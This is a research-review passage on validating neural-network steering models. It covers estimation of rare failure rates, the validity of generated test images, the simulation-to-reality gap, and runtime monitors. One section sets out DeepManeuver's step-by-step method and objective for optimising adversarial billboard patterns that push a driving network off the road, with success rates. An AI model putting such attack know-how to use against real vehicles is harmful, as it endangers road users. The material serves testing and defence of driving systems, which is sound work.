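All these methods depend on the assumed distribution of scenes. In the two-condition example, if dense fog makes up 1% of driving instead of 0.1%, the failure rate is 0.1% instead of 0.01%. The tester can correct the estimate without new simulations by changing the weight of each failure in fog from 0.002 to 0.02, but only after learning the true share of fog.

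Estimated rates of rare failures are especially sensitive to the assumed distribution because they depend on its extremes, where there is little data. For the Scenic example's network that failed above a fog density of 60, raising the bell curve's standard deviation from 20 to 25 increases the failure rate from 0.26% to 1.5%, though the two curves would be hard to tell apart using a small sample of ordinary days.

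Testers can learn part of the distribution from recordings. O'Kelly and colleagues used videos of motorway traffic collected by the US Department of Transportation to train one network to drive like the people in the videos and another to distinguish its driving from theirs. They repeated this to get several driver models, and the differences among the models gave a distribution over driving styles. But they chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves. The recordings also showed people reacting to other people, not to automated cars. Delecki and colleagues' rain model gives the probability of a disturbance at a chosen rain rate, but not how often it rains that hard.

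A formal proof can depend on the conditions it assumes. Researchers had proved that a controller would succeed on a simple simulated driving task whenever the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues later tested the same controller with a small random starting speed, and it failed at a rate of 16 per million. They suggest calculating the highest failure rate over a set of plausible distributions of conditions, and monitoring for unfamiliar conditions once the system is in use.

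The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, due from MIT Press in November 2026, covers failure search, probability estimation, formal methods and monitoring during operation. DNV's *Why Rare Failures Matter for the Assurance of Embodied AI* recommends finding the region where failures are likely, concentrating tests there, and then using importance sampling to certify the failure probability. In this approach, a scene search supplies the proposal distribution for importance sampling.

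The main danger is that the search has missed a kind of failure. Helal and Elvira (2025) warn in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* that traditional estimators can overlook whole groups of failures. They combine a form of splitting with several adaptive proposals to reduce this risk. A simpler precaution is to also draw some scenes from the ordinary distribution. If these make up a tenth of the tests, no weight can exceed ten, and the tester still has a chance of finding failures that the search missed.

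## Whether the generated images are valid tests

A failure rate is misleading if it includes failures caused by invalid tests. A generated image can be invalid because the car's camera could not have produced it, or because the change that made it also changed the correct steering angle. In the second case, the tester may count a correct answer as a failure.

Darkening a photograph can produce an unrealistic image. Suppose a search subtracts 200 from every pixel value in a photograph of a road at noon. The tarmac, verge and lane markings all turn black or nearly black. A real camera would lengthen its exposure in dim light, and at night the headlights would light the lane. A network that steers badly on this image has failed in a situation it is unlikely to encounter, and no driver could choose a steering angle from the image either.

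Moving a photograph sideways changes the correct steering angle. If a lane 3.6 metres wide spans 200 pixels near the bottom of the image, moving the image 50 pixels to the right makes the car appear 0.9 metres further left in its lane, so it should steer further right. The Nvidia team relabelled DAVE-2's shifted training images for this reason. A tester who keeps the original angle could count DAVE-2's correction as an error.

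### How often generators produce invalid images

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) looked for images unlike the training data. They trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the same data as the networks under test. A VAE compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so they rejected any image whose reconstruction score fell below a threshold. They set the threshold for handwritten digits (MNIST) to separate them from pictures of clothing, and the threshold for photographs of house numbers (SVHN) to separate them from pictures of animals and vehicles.

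The VAE screened images from three generators, with four networks for each data set. DeepXplore and DLFuzz follow gradients, and DLFuzz adds faint noise to a seed image. DeepConcolic combines ordinary runs of a network with symbolic analysis. On average, the VAE rejected 42% of the images, and it rejected all of DeepConcolic's.

The share of DeepXplore's digit images that the VAE rejected depended heavily on the constraint. The VAE rejected over 90% of the images with an altered rectangle, but under 1% of those with small dark patches, which hardly show against MNIST's black background. With the lighting constraint, it rejected 94% of the images for one network, 63% for another, and under 1% for the other two.

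Invalid images can also inflate neuron coverage. On one small network, 100 valid DeepXplore images covered 69.2% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised coverage to 80.8%. Another 100 valid images might also have raised it, but a search that rewards coverage does not select for validity.

The rejection rates depend on the generative model used for screening. Dola and colleagues repeated the screening with PixelCNN++, which estimates an image's probability directly. PixelCNN++ rejected all of DLFuzz's digits, while the VAE had rejected at most 46% for any network. But it rejected a smaller share of DeepXplore's images than the VAE did.

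In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people to judge the images, and counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it a label from the task's own list. This is a looser standard than realism, because an edited picture of a dog can look very unnatural and still be recognisable as a dog.

Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on networks that classify digits, house numbers and ordinary photographs (ImageNet), starting from seed images of the digit 5 or a pizza. Every generated image made the network give a different answer from the seed's label. Each image was labelled by two of 220 people recruited online, and Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity. The first figure in the table is the share of images that were valid, and the second is the share of those valid images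 that people still gave the seed's label.

| Generator | What it changes | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels, within its constraints | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by small amounts | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | The input of a generative network | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Values inside a generative network | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
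| DeepJanus | The curves of a vector drawing | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | Not tested |

People could read 90% of the house-number images generated by Sinvad, but only 9% of those readable images still looked like a 5. "5" would have been the wrong answer for the other 91%, so counting them all as errors would overstate the network's errors about elevenfold.

DeepJanus is the closest of the five to a scene-parameter search, because it changes a description of the image and then redraws the image from it. This worked well for handwritten digits, which are simple strokes. Its house numbers were black-and-white outlines, and most either became unreadable or turned into another digit.

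Riccio and Tonella also ran Dola and colleagues' VAE check on the same images. It accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, although people could read all of them. DLFuzz often turned the black background slightly grey, which people ignored but which did not occur in the VAE's training images. The 42% rejection rate may therefore overstate how many images were useless as tests. On the photographs, the VAE made the opposite mistake and accepted all of Sinvad's images, including incoherent patchworks that people did not recognise as objects. That sample was tiny, however. The two assessors agreed on only 10 of the 20 images, and they rejected 4 of those 10.

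None of these percentages applies directly to road images. Road photographs have no fixed background, so brightening one doesn't necessarily make it look strange, and a rectangle may cover only sky. The correct answer is also harder to check. A person can see that a 5 has become a 6, but not that the correct steering angle has changed by 0.1, which is a reason to be cautious about Tian and colleagues' estimate that only 2% of DeepTest's failures were false positives. A VAE trained on detailed road images might also be too lenient, as the results on photographs suggest. According to Riccio and Tonella, a VAE trained on images as varied as those photographs learns so many small features that it can reconstruct almost anything.

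### Simulated roads and real cameras

The reference angle that a tester calculates from a simulator's map can still be misleading. In very dense fog, the image shows no lane, so no network could find that angle from the camera alone.

Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test automated driving, said that lighting, shadows, materials and reflections were costly or difficult to reproduce in simulation. A simulator that is good enough to test planning may therefore be unsuitable for testing perception. The engineers thought Gaussian splatting was promising but said that it still had trouble with materials and reflections.

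An image can look natural to people but differ from a real one in ways that affect a network. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) reports that people rated simulated road images 3.89 for naturalness on average, compared with 3.98 for real ones. Lane-detection scores still fell by 2–5% in tests across the two kinds of image, and the paper notes possible differences in texture, scale and lighting.

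According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), such differences can lead to false alarms, which are simulated failures that don't happen in reality, and to false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose a real failure.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured both on a one-sixteenth-scale model car. They built a virtual copy of its 11-metre indoor track from a photograph and matched the virtual camera to the real one. They trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each environment, using 30 laps of human driving in each. All six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

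The team then altered the camera images during 642 single-lap runs. Most runs used one of 19 corruptions, such as blur, fog or extra brightness, at one of five strengths. The rest added an adversarial pattern designed to push the steering left or right. The table shows the totals for the three networks combined.

| | Simulated car | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptions: laps with any failure | 197 of 285 (69%) | 206 of 285 (72%) |
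| Corruptions: car left the track and couldn't return | 152 of 285 (53%) | 191 of 285 (67%) |
| Adversarial patterns: laps with any failure | 32 of 36 (89%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |

The corruptions caused about as many failures in simulation as on the physical car, but the physical car's failures were more often severe. The adversarial patterns worked less often on the physical car than in simulation. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are harder to attack because they are noisier and more varied than simulated ones.

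Although their totals were similar, the simulated and physical cars often disagreed on individual tests, and they had the same severity score in only 58% of the corruption tests. The physical car failed 25 (29%) of 86 tests that the simulated car passed, so the simulation gave false confidence in those cases. The networks' uncertainty in simulation helped to identify them. Stocco and colleagues measured this uncertainty by switching off random neurons and checking how much the steering angle varied. Repeating on the physical car only the 42 tests with the highest uncertainty would have caught 21 of the 25 failures.

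The disagreements may have causes other than image quality. The two environments used separately trained networks, and the physical car's motors responded with a delay. Each test also ran only once in each environment, so some disagreements may be ordinary variation between runs. Even in the physical tests, software added the fog to the camera's images.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separated the effects of the images from those of the car. The experiment ran a small physical car on fully simulated images, then on real images with virtual obstacles pasted in, and compared both with pure simulation and ordinary physical driving. Differences in what the sensors recorded changed the driving more than differences in how the car responded to commands. Driving with pasted obstacles came closest to ordinary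 physical driving, which suggests that testers should keep as much of the real camera image as possible.

### Repainting simulated images

Another approach is to make simulated images look more like photographs. Stocco and colleagues did this with CycleGAN, a generative network that, like DeepRoad's UNIT, converts images from one style to another. They needed to estimate the physical car's position on the track, so they trained a second network to predict it from the converted images, using the positions recorded by the simulator. This network also gave them a practical test of whether the converted images were valid. Its average error on real images was 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide. The error would have been much larger if CycleGAN had regularly moved the lane, although an average can hide occasional bad conversions.

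General measures of image quality are less dependable. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing* (2024) compared 13 of them on two image-conversion models and found them inconsistent across driving tasks.

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024), Baresi, Hu and colleagues used diffusion models to add conditions that a simulator lacks. These models generate an image by removing noise step by step. The team compared three methods. Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a request such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road pixels and repaints everything else. Inpainting with refinement does the same, then reworks the whole image so that the two parts match. Diffusion took about one to two seconds per image, so they trained a CycleGAN to imitate the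 results in 12 milliseconds.

To check that the original steering angle is still correct, another network marks the road in the original and repainted images, and the program rejects the new image if the overlap score for the two marked areas is below 0.9. Baresi and colleagues also left out snow and rain because a slippery road may require different steering. DeepRoad had used both and assumed that the angle stayed the same.

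People compared 108 pairs of images and reached a clear verdict on 87. The check accepted 51 of these 87 pairs, but in 3 of them (about 6%) the generated image showed a different road. Baresi and colleagues report this error rate as 3% because they divide by all 87 pairs. The check could also miss a lane marking that moved or disappeared within the road's outline.

They then tested DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer transformer network in nine conditions, which gives 36 simulated drives per method.

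| Method | Images rejected by the road check | Failures in 36 drives |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 |

Instruction editing produced over two-thirds of the 600 failures, but it also had the highest rejection rate, and people rated its images as the least realistic. Some of its failures may be genuine, because its images differed most from the training data and a real car can meet unfamiliar conditions. But choosing a method by failure count alone would mean choosing the one with the least realistic images.

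In CARLA, the repainted images led InterFuser to run 25 red lights and hit three vehicles, compared with none in the original simulator. The road check also covered traffic lights, but it compared only their shapes, not their colors. It would have passed an image in which a red light had turned green, so someone would need to check the 25 images before blaming InterFuser.

### What a stronger search exploits

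Pixel searches are the most likely to produce images that no camera would. Keeping the image close to the seed preserves the correct angle but doesn't make the change physically possible. In Chernikova and colleagues' attack, the typical change was too small for an ordinary image file to store. Geometric transformations such as translation and rotation more often change the correct angle. Scene-parameter searches usually get the angle right because the scene's layout is known, but any flaws in the renderer affect their images. They can also get the angle wrong if the reference omits something, such as the road's grip in snow.

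A stronger optimizer makes all these problems worse because it searches for large errors whatever their cause. In a made-up example, a renderer draws wet tarmac wrongly in 1% of scenes, which causes a steering error of 0.5, while the network's real weaknesses never cause an error above 0.3. A random test has a 1% chance of hitting the rendering flaw, but a search that returns the worst of 1,000 random scenes will almost always return the flaw instead of a real weakness. Simulated physics has the same problem, and *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) warns that controllers tuned in simulation may exploit a stability that real cars lack.

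A tester can make the search favour valid images. Dola and colleagues added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective and ran 200 seeds on each of four digit networks, with at most 30 steps per seed. The number of valid failures rose from 36 to 191, although about three-quarters of the searches still found none. But they used the same VAE to decide which failures were valid, so some of the 191 may be invalid images that it wrongly accepted. A check that was not part of the search, such as PixelCNN++ or a human assessor, would give a more trustworthy count.

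## From a wrong steering angle to a car leaving its lane

Even when a test image is valid and the steering angle is clearly wrong, the car may stay in its lane. *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) gives two reasons: the steering can only turn so far in a fraction of a second, and the network processes dozens of images per second, so later outputs quickly replace the wrong one. But small errors can do more harm than their size suggests, because errors in the same direction add up.

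### A brief error and a lasting one

The bicycle model is a simple way to calculate this. It treats the car as two wheels in line and ignores tyre slip. If the front wheels are wrong by a small angle δ (in radians) for t seconds, the car moves sideways by about

v² · δ · t² / (2L)

where v is the speed and L is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear wheels. The table assumes a straight road, a speed of 15 metres per second and a wheelbase of 2.7 metres.

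| Error at the front wheels | Sideways shift after 2 seconds |
|---|---|
| 3° for 0.1 s, then straight ahead | 0.85 m |
| 3° for 0.1 s, then 0.5° back until the car is parallel to the lane | 0.15 m |
| 0.5° for 2 s, always to the same side | 1.45 m |
| 0.5° for 2 s, to a random side every 0.1 s | typically 0.38 m |

A car 1.84 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.88 metres of space on each side. The constant half-degree error takes it over the line after 1.6 seconds, while the brief error does little harm if the network corrects it. On a single-image test, the brief error would look six times as bad as the constant one. The last two rows have the same average error on single images, but the constant error moves the car almost four times as far.

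The half-degree here is the error left after any correction. If a network steers back by one degree for every metre the car is off centre, a car with a half-degree steering bias could settle half a metre to one side, where the correction cancels the bias.

### How well single-image errors predict driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks in CARLA with different data, designs and training methods. They measured each network's error on recorded images, then let it drive 25 routes in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather.

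Codevilla and colleagues found a correlation with a magnitude of only 0.39 between mean squared error on front-camera images and the share of routes completed. They had first discarded the half of the results with the largest errors, which probably weakened the correlation. But even two networks with the same mean squared error in the new town, 0.0066, completed very different shares of their routes, 4% and 56%.

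Adding images recorded by cameras facing 30 degrees left and right raised the correlation to 0.77. These images show roughly how the road would look from a car that had turned off course, so they test whether the network steers back. Recordings of good driving mostly don't test this.

The choice of error measure also mattered. The average absolute error had a correlation of 0.61. The correlation was 0.64 for a measure that counts an output as wrong if it misses the expert's angle by more than a set percentage. In 12 comparisons between networks, this measure correctly identified the network that drove best 10 times, while mean squared error did so 6 times. Random guessing would be right about 4 times.

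Codevilla and colleagues also expected a lasting bias to matter more than random errors, as in the worked example. But adding up the errors over consecutive frames did not improve the correlation, possibly because the recordings stay close to the expert's path and so can't show how the network would react after drifting. Brief errors can also be serious when there is no time to recover. One network had a similar average error to another that completed most trials, but it crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

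*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined whether large errors on recorded images always lead to safety violations when the network drives. The extended study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), found that they did, but that tests on recorded images missed many of the violations that occurred in closed-loop tests, so a small error did not show that the network would drive safely.

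If Ul Haq and colleagues' large errors lasted for many frames, as errors caused by the road or weather usually would, their finding is compatible with von Stein and colleagues' point that one wrong output rarely matters.

Stocco and colleagues reject mean squared error as a guide to driving performance because testers cannot trace how small errors build up into a failure. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella published a replication of the comparison in 2023. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) cite that replication and Ul Haq and colleagues' work as evidence that tests on recorded images are inadequate for finding failures of the whole system.

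### Designing a billboard while the car moves

Scene-parameter searches need little adaptation to closed-loop testing. The searches on TaxiNet and on Boloor and colleagues' black lines already scored whole drives, so the network scored better if it recovered quickly. Gradient attacks are harder to adapt. DeepBillboard optimizes its pattern on a recorded drive, but once the pattern pushes the car off that path, the camera views the billboard from positions that the optimization didn't cover.

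DeepManeuver, von Stein and colleagues' method, therefore updates the pattern during a simulated drive:

1. Drive the car towards a grey billboard and record the camera image.
2. Choose a target steering angle, such as hard left.
3. Use projected gradient descent to find a pattern that moves the network's output towards the target.
4. Put the pattern on the billboard, let the car drive one step, and record the new image and the steering that the car carried out.
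5. Repeat from step 2 until the car is close to leaving the road or has passed the billboard.

In step 3, the general objective is to minimise

loss( f(xₙ + p), target ) + Σ loss( f(xₜ + p), sₜ ), summed over the earlier images

where p is the pattern, xₙ is the latest image and sₜ is the steering that the car carried out at the earlier time t. The second part is needed because the finished billboard stays the same throughout a test drive. If the final pattern no longer caused the earlier steering, the car would never reach the positions where the later images were recorded. The gradient passes only through the network, so the simulator doesn't have to be differentiable.

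When the goal was simply to drive the car off the road, von Stein and colleagues minimised the average of the network's outputs minus the recorded steering, with the sign set by the target direction. The recorded steering doesn't depend on the pattern, so subtracting it has no effect on the gradient. The search therefore pushes the outputs on all images in one direction, and the objective has no term that preserves the earlier steering. The method's main advantage over DeepBillboard in these tests is that its images show the road as the car leaves its normal path.

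The DeepManeuver paper tested a DAVE-2 network in the BeamNG simulator and compared its method with DeepBillboard. The published DeepBillboard code did not run, so the paper used its own version. It also tested an improved DeepBillboard that adds random noise during the search and uses a second recording of normal driving. The table shows the percentage of test drives in which the car left the road or crashed as intended, averaged over billboards divided into 5×5, 10×10 and 15×15 coloured cells.

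| Road and intended direction | DeepBillboard | Improved DeepBillboard | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, left | 0.2% | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| Straight, right | 99.1% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| Right-hand curve, left | 8.9% | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| Right-hand curve, right | 22.8% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Left-hand curve, left | 0.5% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Left-hand curve, right | 25.3% | 32.1% | 40.9% |
| Average | 26.1% | 38.3% | 46.9% |

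DeepManeuver's average is 20.7 percentage points above DeepBillboard's. About 12 of those points come from the noise and the second recording, which leaves fewer than 9 for updating the pattern during the drive. DeepBillboard already uses many frames, so the comparison doesn't show how well an attack on a single image would work.

The direction in which the car was pushed mattered more than the method. Pushing it to the right was much easier than to the left, possibly because the training track had five right-hand curves and only one left-hand curve.

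The average steering change was a poor guide to these results. On the straight road, DeepManeuver's leftward patterns succeeded in 21% to 30% of drives, depending on the number of cells, although they moved the steering slightly to the right on average. Von Stein and colleagues attribute the rightward average to the unsuccessful drives, which veered slightly right.

The search also missed good patterns. A 10×10 or 15×15 billboard can display any 5×5 pattern, so a perfect search should do at least as well with more cells. But on the right-hand curve, DeepManeuver's success rate at pushing the car left fell from 54.6% with 25 cells to 3.4% with 225. Von Stein and colleagues suggest that patterns with more cells fit the images used in the search too closely.

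DeepManeuver can also design patterns meant to send the car along a particular path. These made the car hit the billboard in nearly every test, cut a corner in 68.4% of tests and change lanes in just over half. Designing a pattern took up to 405 seconds on average, compared with 53 seconds for DeepBillboard from the same starting distance.

### Changing the image throughout a drive

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco applied the simpler changes used in metamorphic tests to every camera image during a drive. They tested 32 types of change on DAVE-2 networks that controlled both speed and steering, in Udacity's simulator and in one for the Donkey Car, a small model car. They tested each type at five strengths on each of ten roads, for 50 drives per simulator. Without any changes, both networks completed every road.

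| Change to the image | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| Fog filter | 54% | 90% |
| Snow filter | 30% | 96% |
| Brightness | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Shifted image | 20% | 64% |
| False colours | 24% | 82% |
| Increased saturation | 68% | 46% |

These are average-case figures over a list of strengths that the testers chose, like the percentages from DeepTest's grid. They also depend on the simulator. Snow caused most drives to fail in one simulator and almost none in the other, while contrast did more harm in the second. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the difference is probably due to how the simulators model the car's movement, but the two networks were also trained separately.

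Some of these failures had little to do with steering. With increased saturation in the Donkey Car simulator, all 27 failed drives exceeded the 200-second time limit without leaving the road. A test of single steering angles would not have detected these timeouts.

Retraining on the altered images seemed to help in Udacity's simulated weather, which was not in the training data. The share of roads completed rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 42% to 78% in rain. It also rose from 64% to 78% in normal conditions. The retraining used new roads as well as altered images, so some of the improvement may come from the additional driving data.

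The largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% of roads completed under a dark sky, probably contains a misprint. The paper reports 15 roads, but the other percentages and failure counts fit 14. With 14 roads, seven failures in the dark would mean that 50% were completed rather than 5%.

### Relations as a warning during the drive

A car can also check metamorphic relations while driving and raise an alarm when the network violates them. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, developed a monitor that runs the network on each camera image and on a transformed copy. Four of its relations require nearly the same steering after a change in brightness, a colour change, noise or blur. The fifth uses a mirror image, which should reverse the steering. Its violation is

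|f(x) + f(mirror image of x)|

This relation can detect the kind of lasting bias in the worked example. If a network steers symmetrically except for a constant bias b, the two outputs add up to 2b. The other four relations compare two outputs that both contain b, so the bias cancels out.

The monitor averages violations over ten frames, weighting recent frames more heavily, and raises an alarm if the result is more than 10% above the highest value from seven normal laps. Ayerdi and colleagues tested it on recordings of a small physical rover on two indoor circuits. They disturbed the driving with image filters, physical changes such as an obstacle or covered lines, or deliberately faulty networks. The rover ended up leaving the track in some recordings and completed the lap in others. The table shows how often the mirror relation raised an alarm.

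| Disturbance | Circuit 1: left the track | Circuit 1: stayed on | Circuit 2: left the track | Circuit 2: stayed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | – | 10% |
| Image filters | 35% | 50% | 65% | 8% |
| Physical changes | 44% | 22% | 56% | 44% |
| Faulty network | 100% | 53% | 100% | 23% |

With image filters on the first circuit, the monitor raised alarms more often when the rover stayed on the track than when it left. One reason may be that the rover usually left the track within about seven seconds of a filter starting, which gave the monitor little time, whereas the harmless recordings lasted a whole lap.

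The results for faulty networks are much better. The alarm threshold was too low, but every recording in which a faulty network left the track had a higher violation score than every recording in which one stayed on it. A higher threshold could have separated the two groups perfectly, although Ayerdi and colleagues would have needed both sets of scores to choose it.

The best relation also depended on the network. On recordings of DAVE-2 in Udacity's simulator, the mirror relation detected 54% of failures in bad weather and 43% of those from faulty networks, while the colour relation detected 17% and 88% respectively. A variational autoencoder, which flags unfamiliar images instead of inconsistent steering, detected every weather failure but raised false alarms in 17% of normal driving. A metamorphic violation can therefore predict a real failure, but how well depends on the relation, the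 threshold and the cause of the failure.

Ayerdi and colleagues scored the alarms after the drives, so the tests don't show whether a car could have stopped in time. For filters on the rover, the monitor became much less accurate when the alarm had to come one or two seconds before the rover left the track, but for faulty networks, requiring an alarm four seconds ahead made almost no difference.

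### Newer driving models

Most of this closed-loop evidence comes from versions of DAVE-2. Von Stein and colleagues expect billboard attacks to work less well on better networks. Wong and colleagues' simulator tests, in which the rest of the driving system could override a wrong prediction, support this expectation.

The collision rates in Bouzidi and colleagues' attacks are harder to interpret. In its original form, the NAVSIM benchmark has the planner choose a path once, then simulates the car following it for four seconds without showing the planner new images. On the road, a planner could use new images to correct a bad path, although an attacker who altered every image could keep misleading it.

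InterFuser ran red lights when tested on Baresi and colleagues' repainted images, which suggests that changes in weather may also affect behaviour other than steering. In their 2026 tests of newer agents, Bulat and colleagues varied the road and traffic but not the weather or light.
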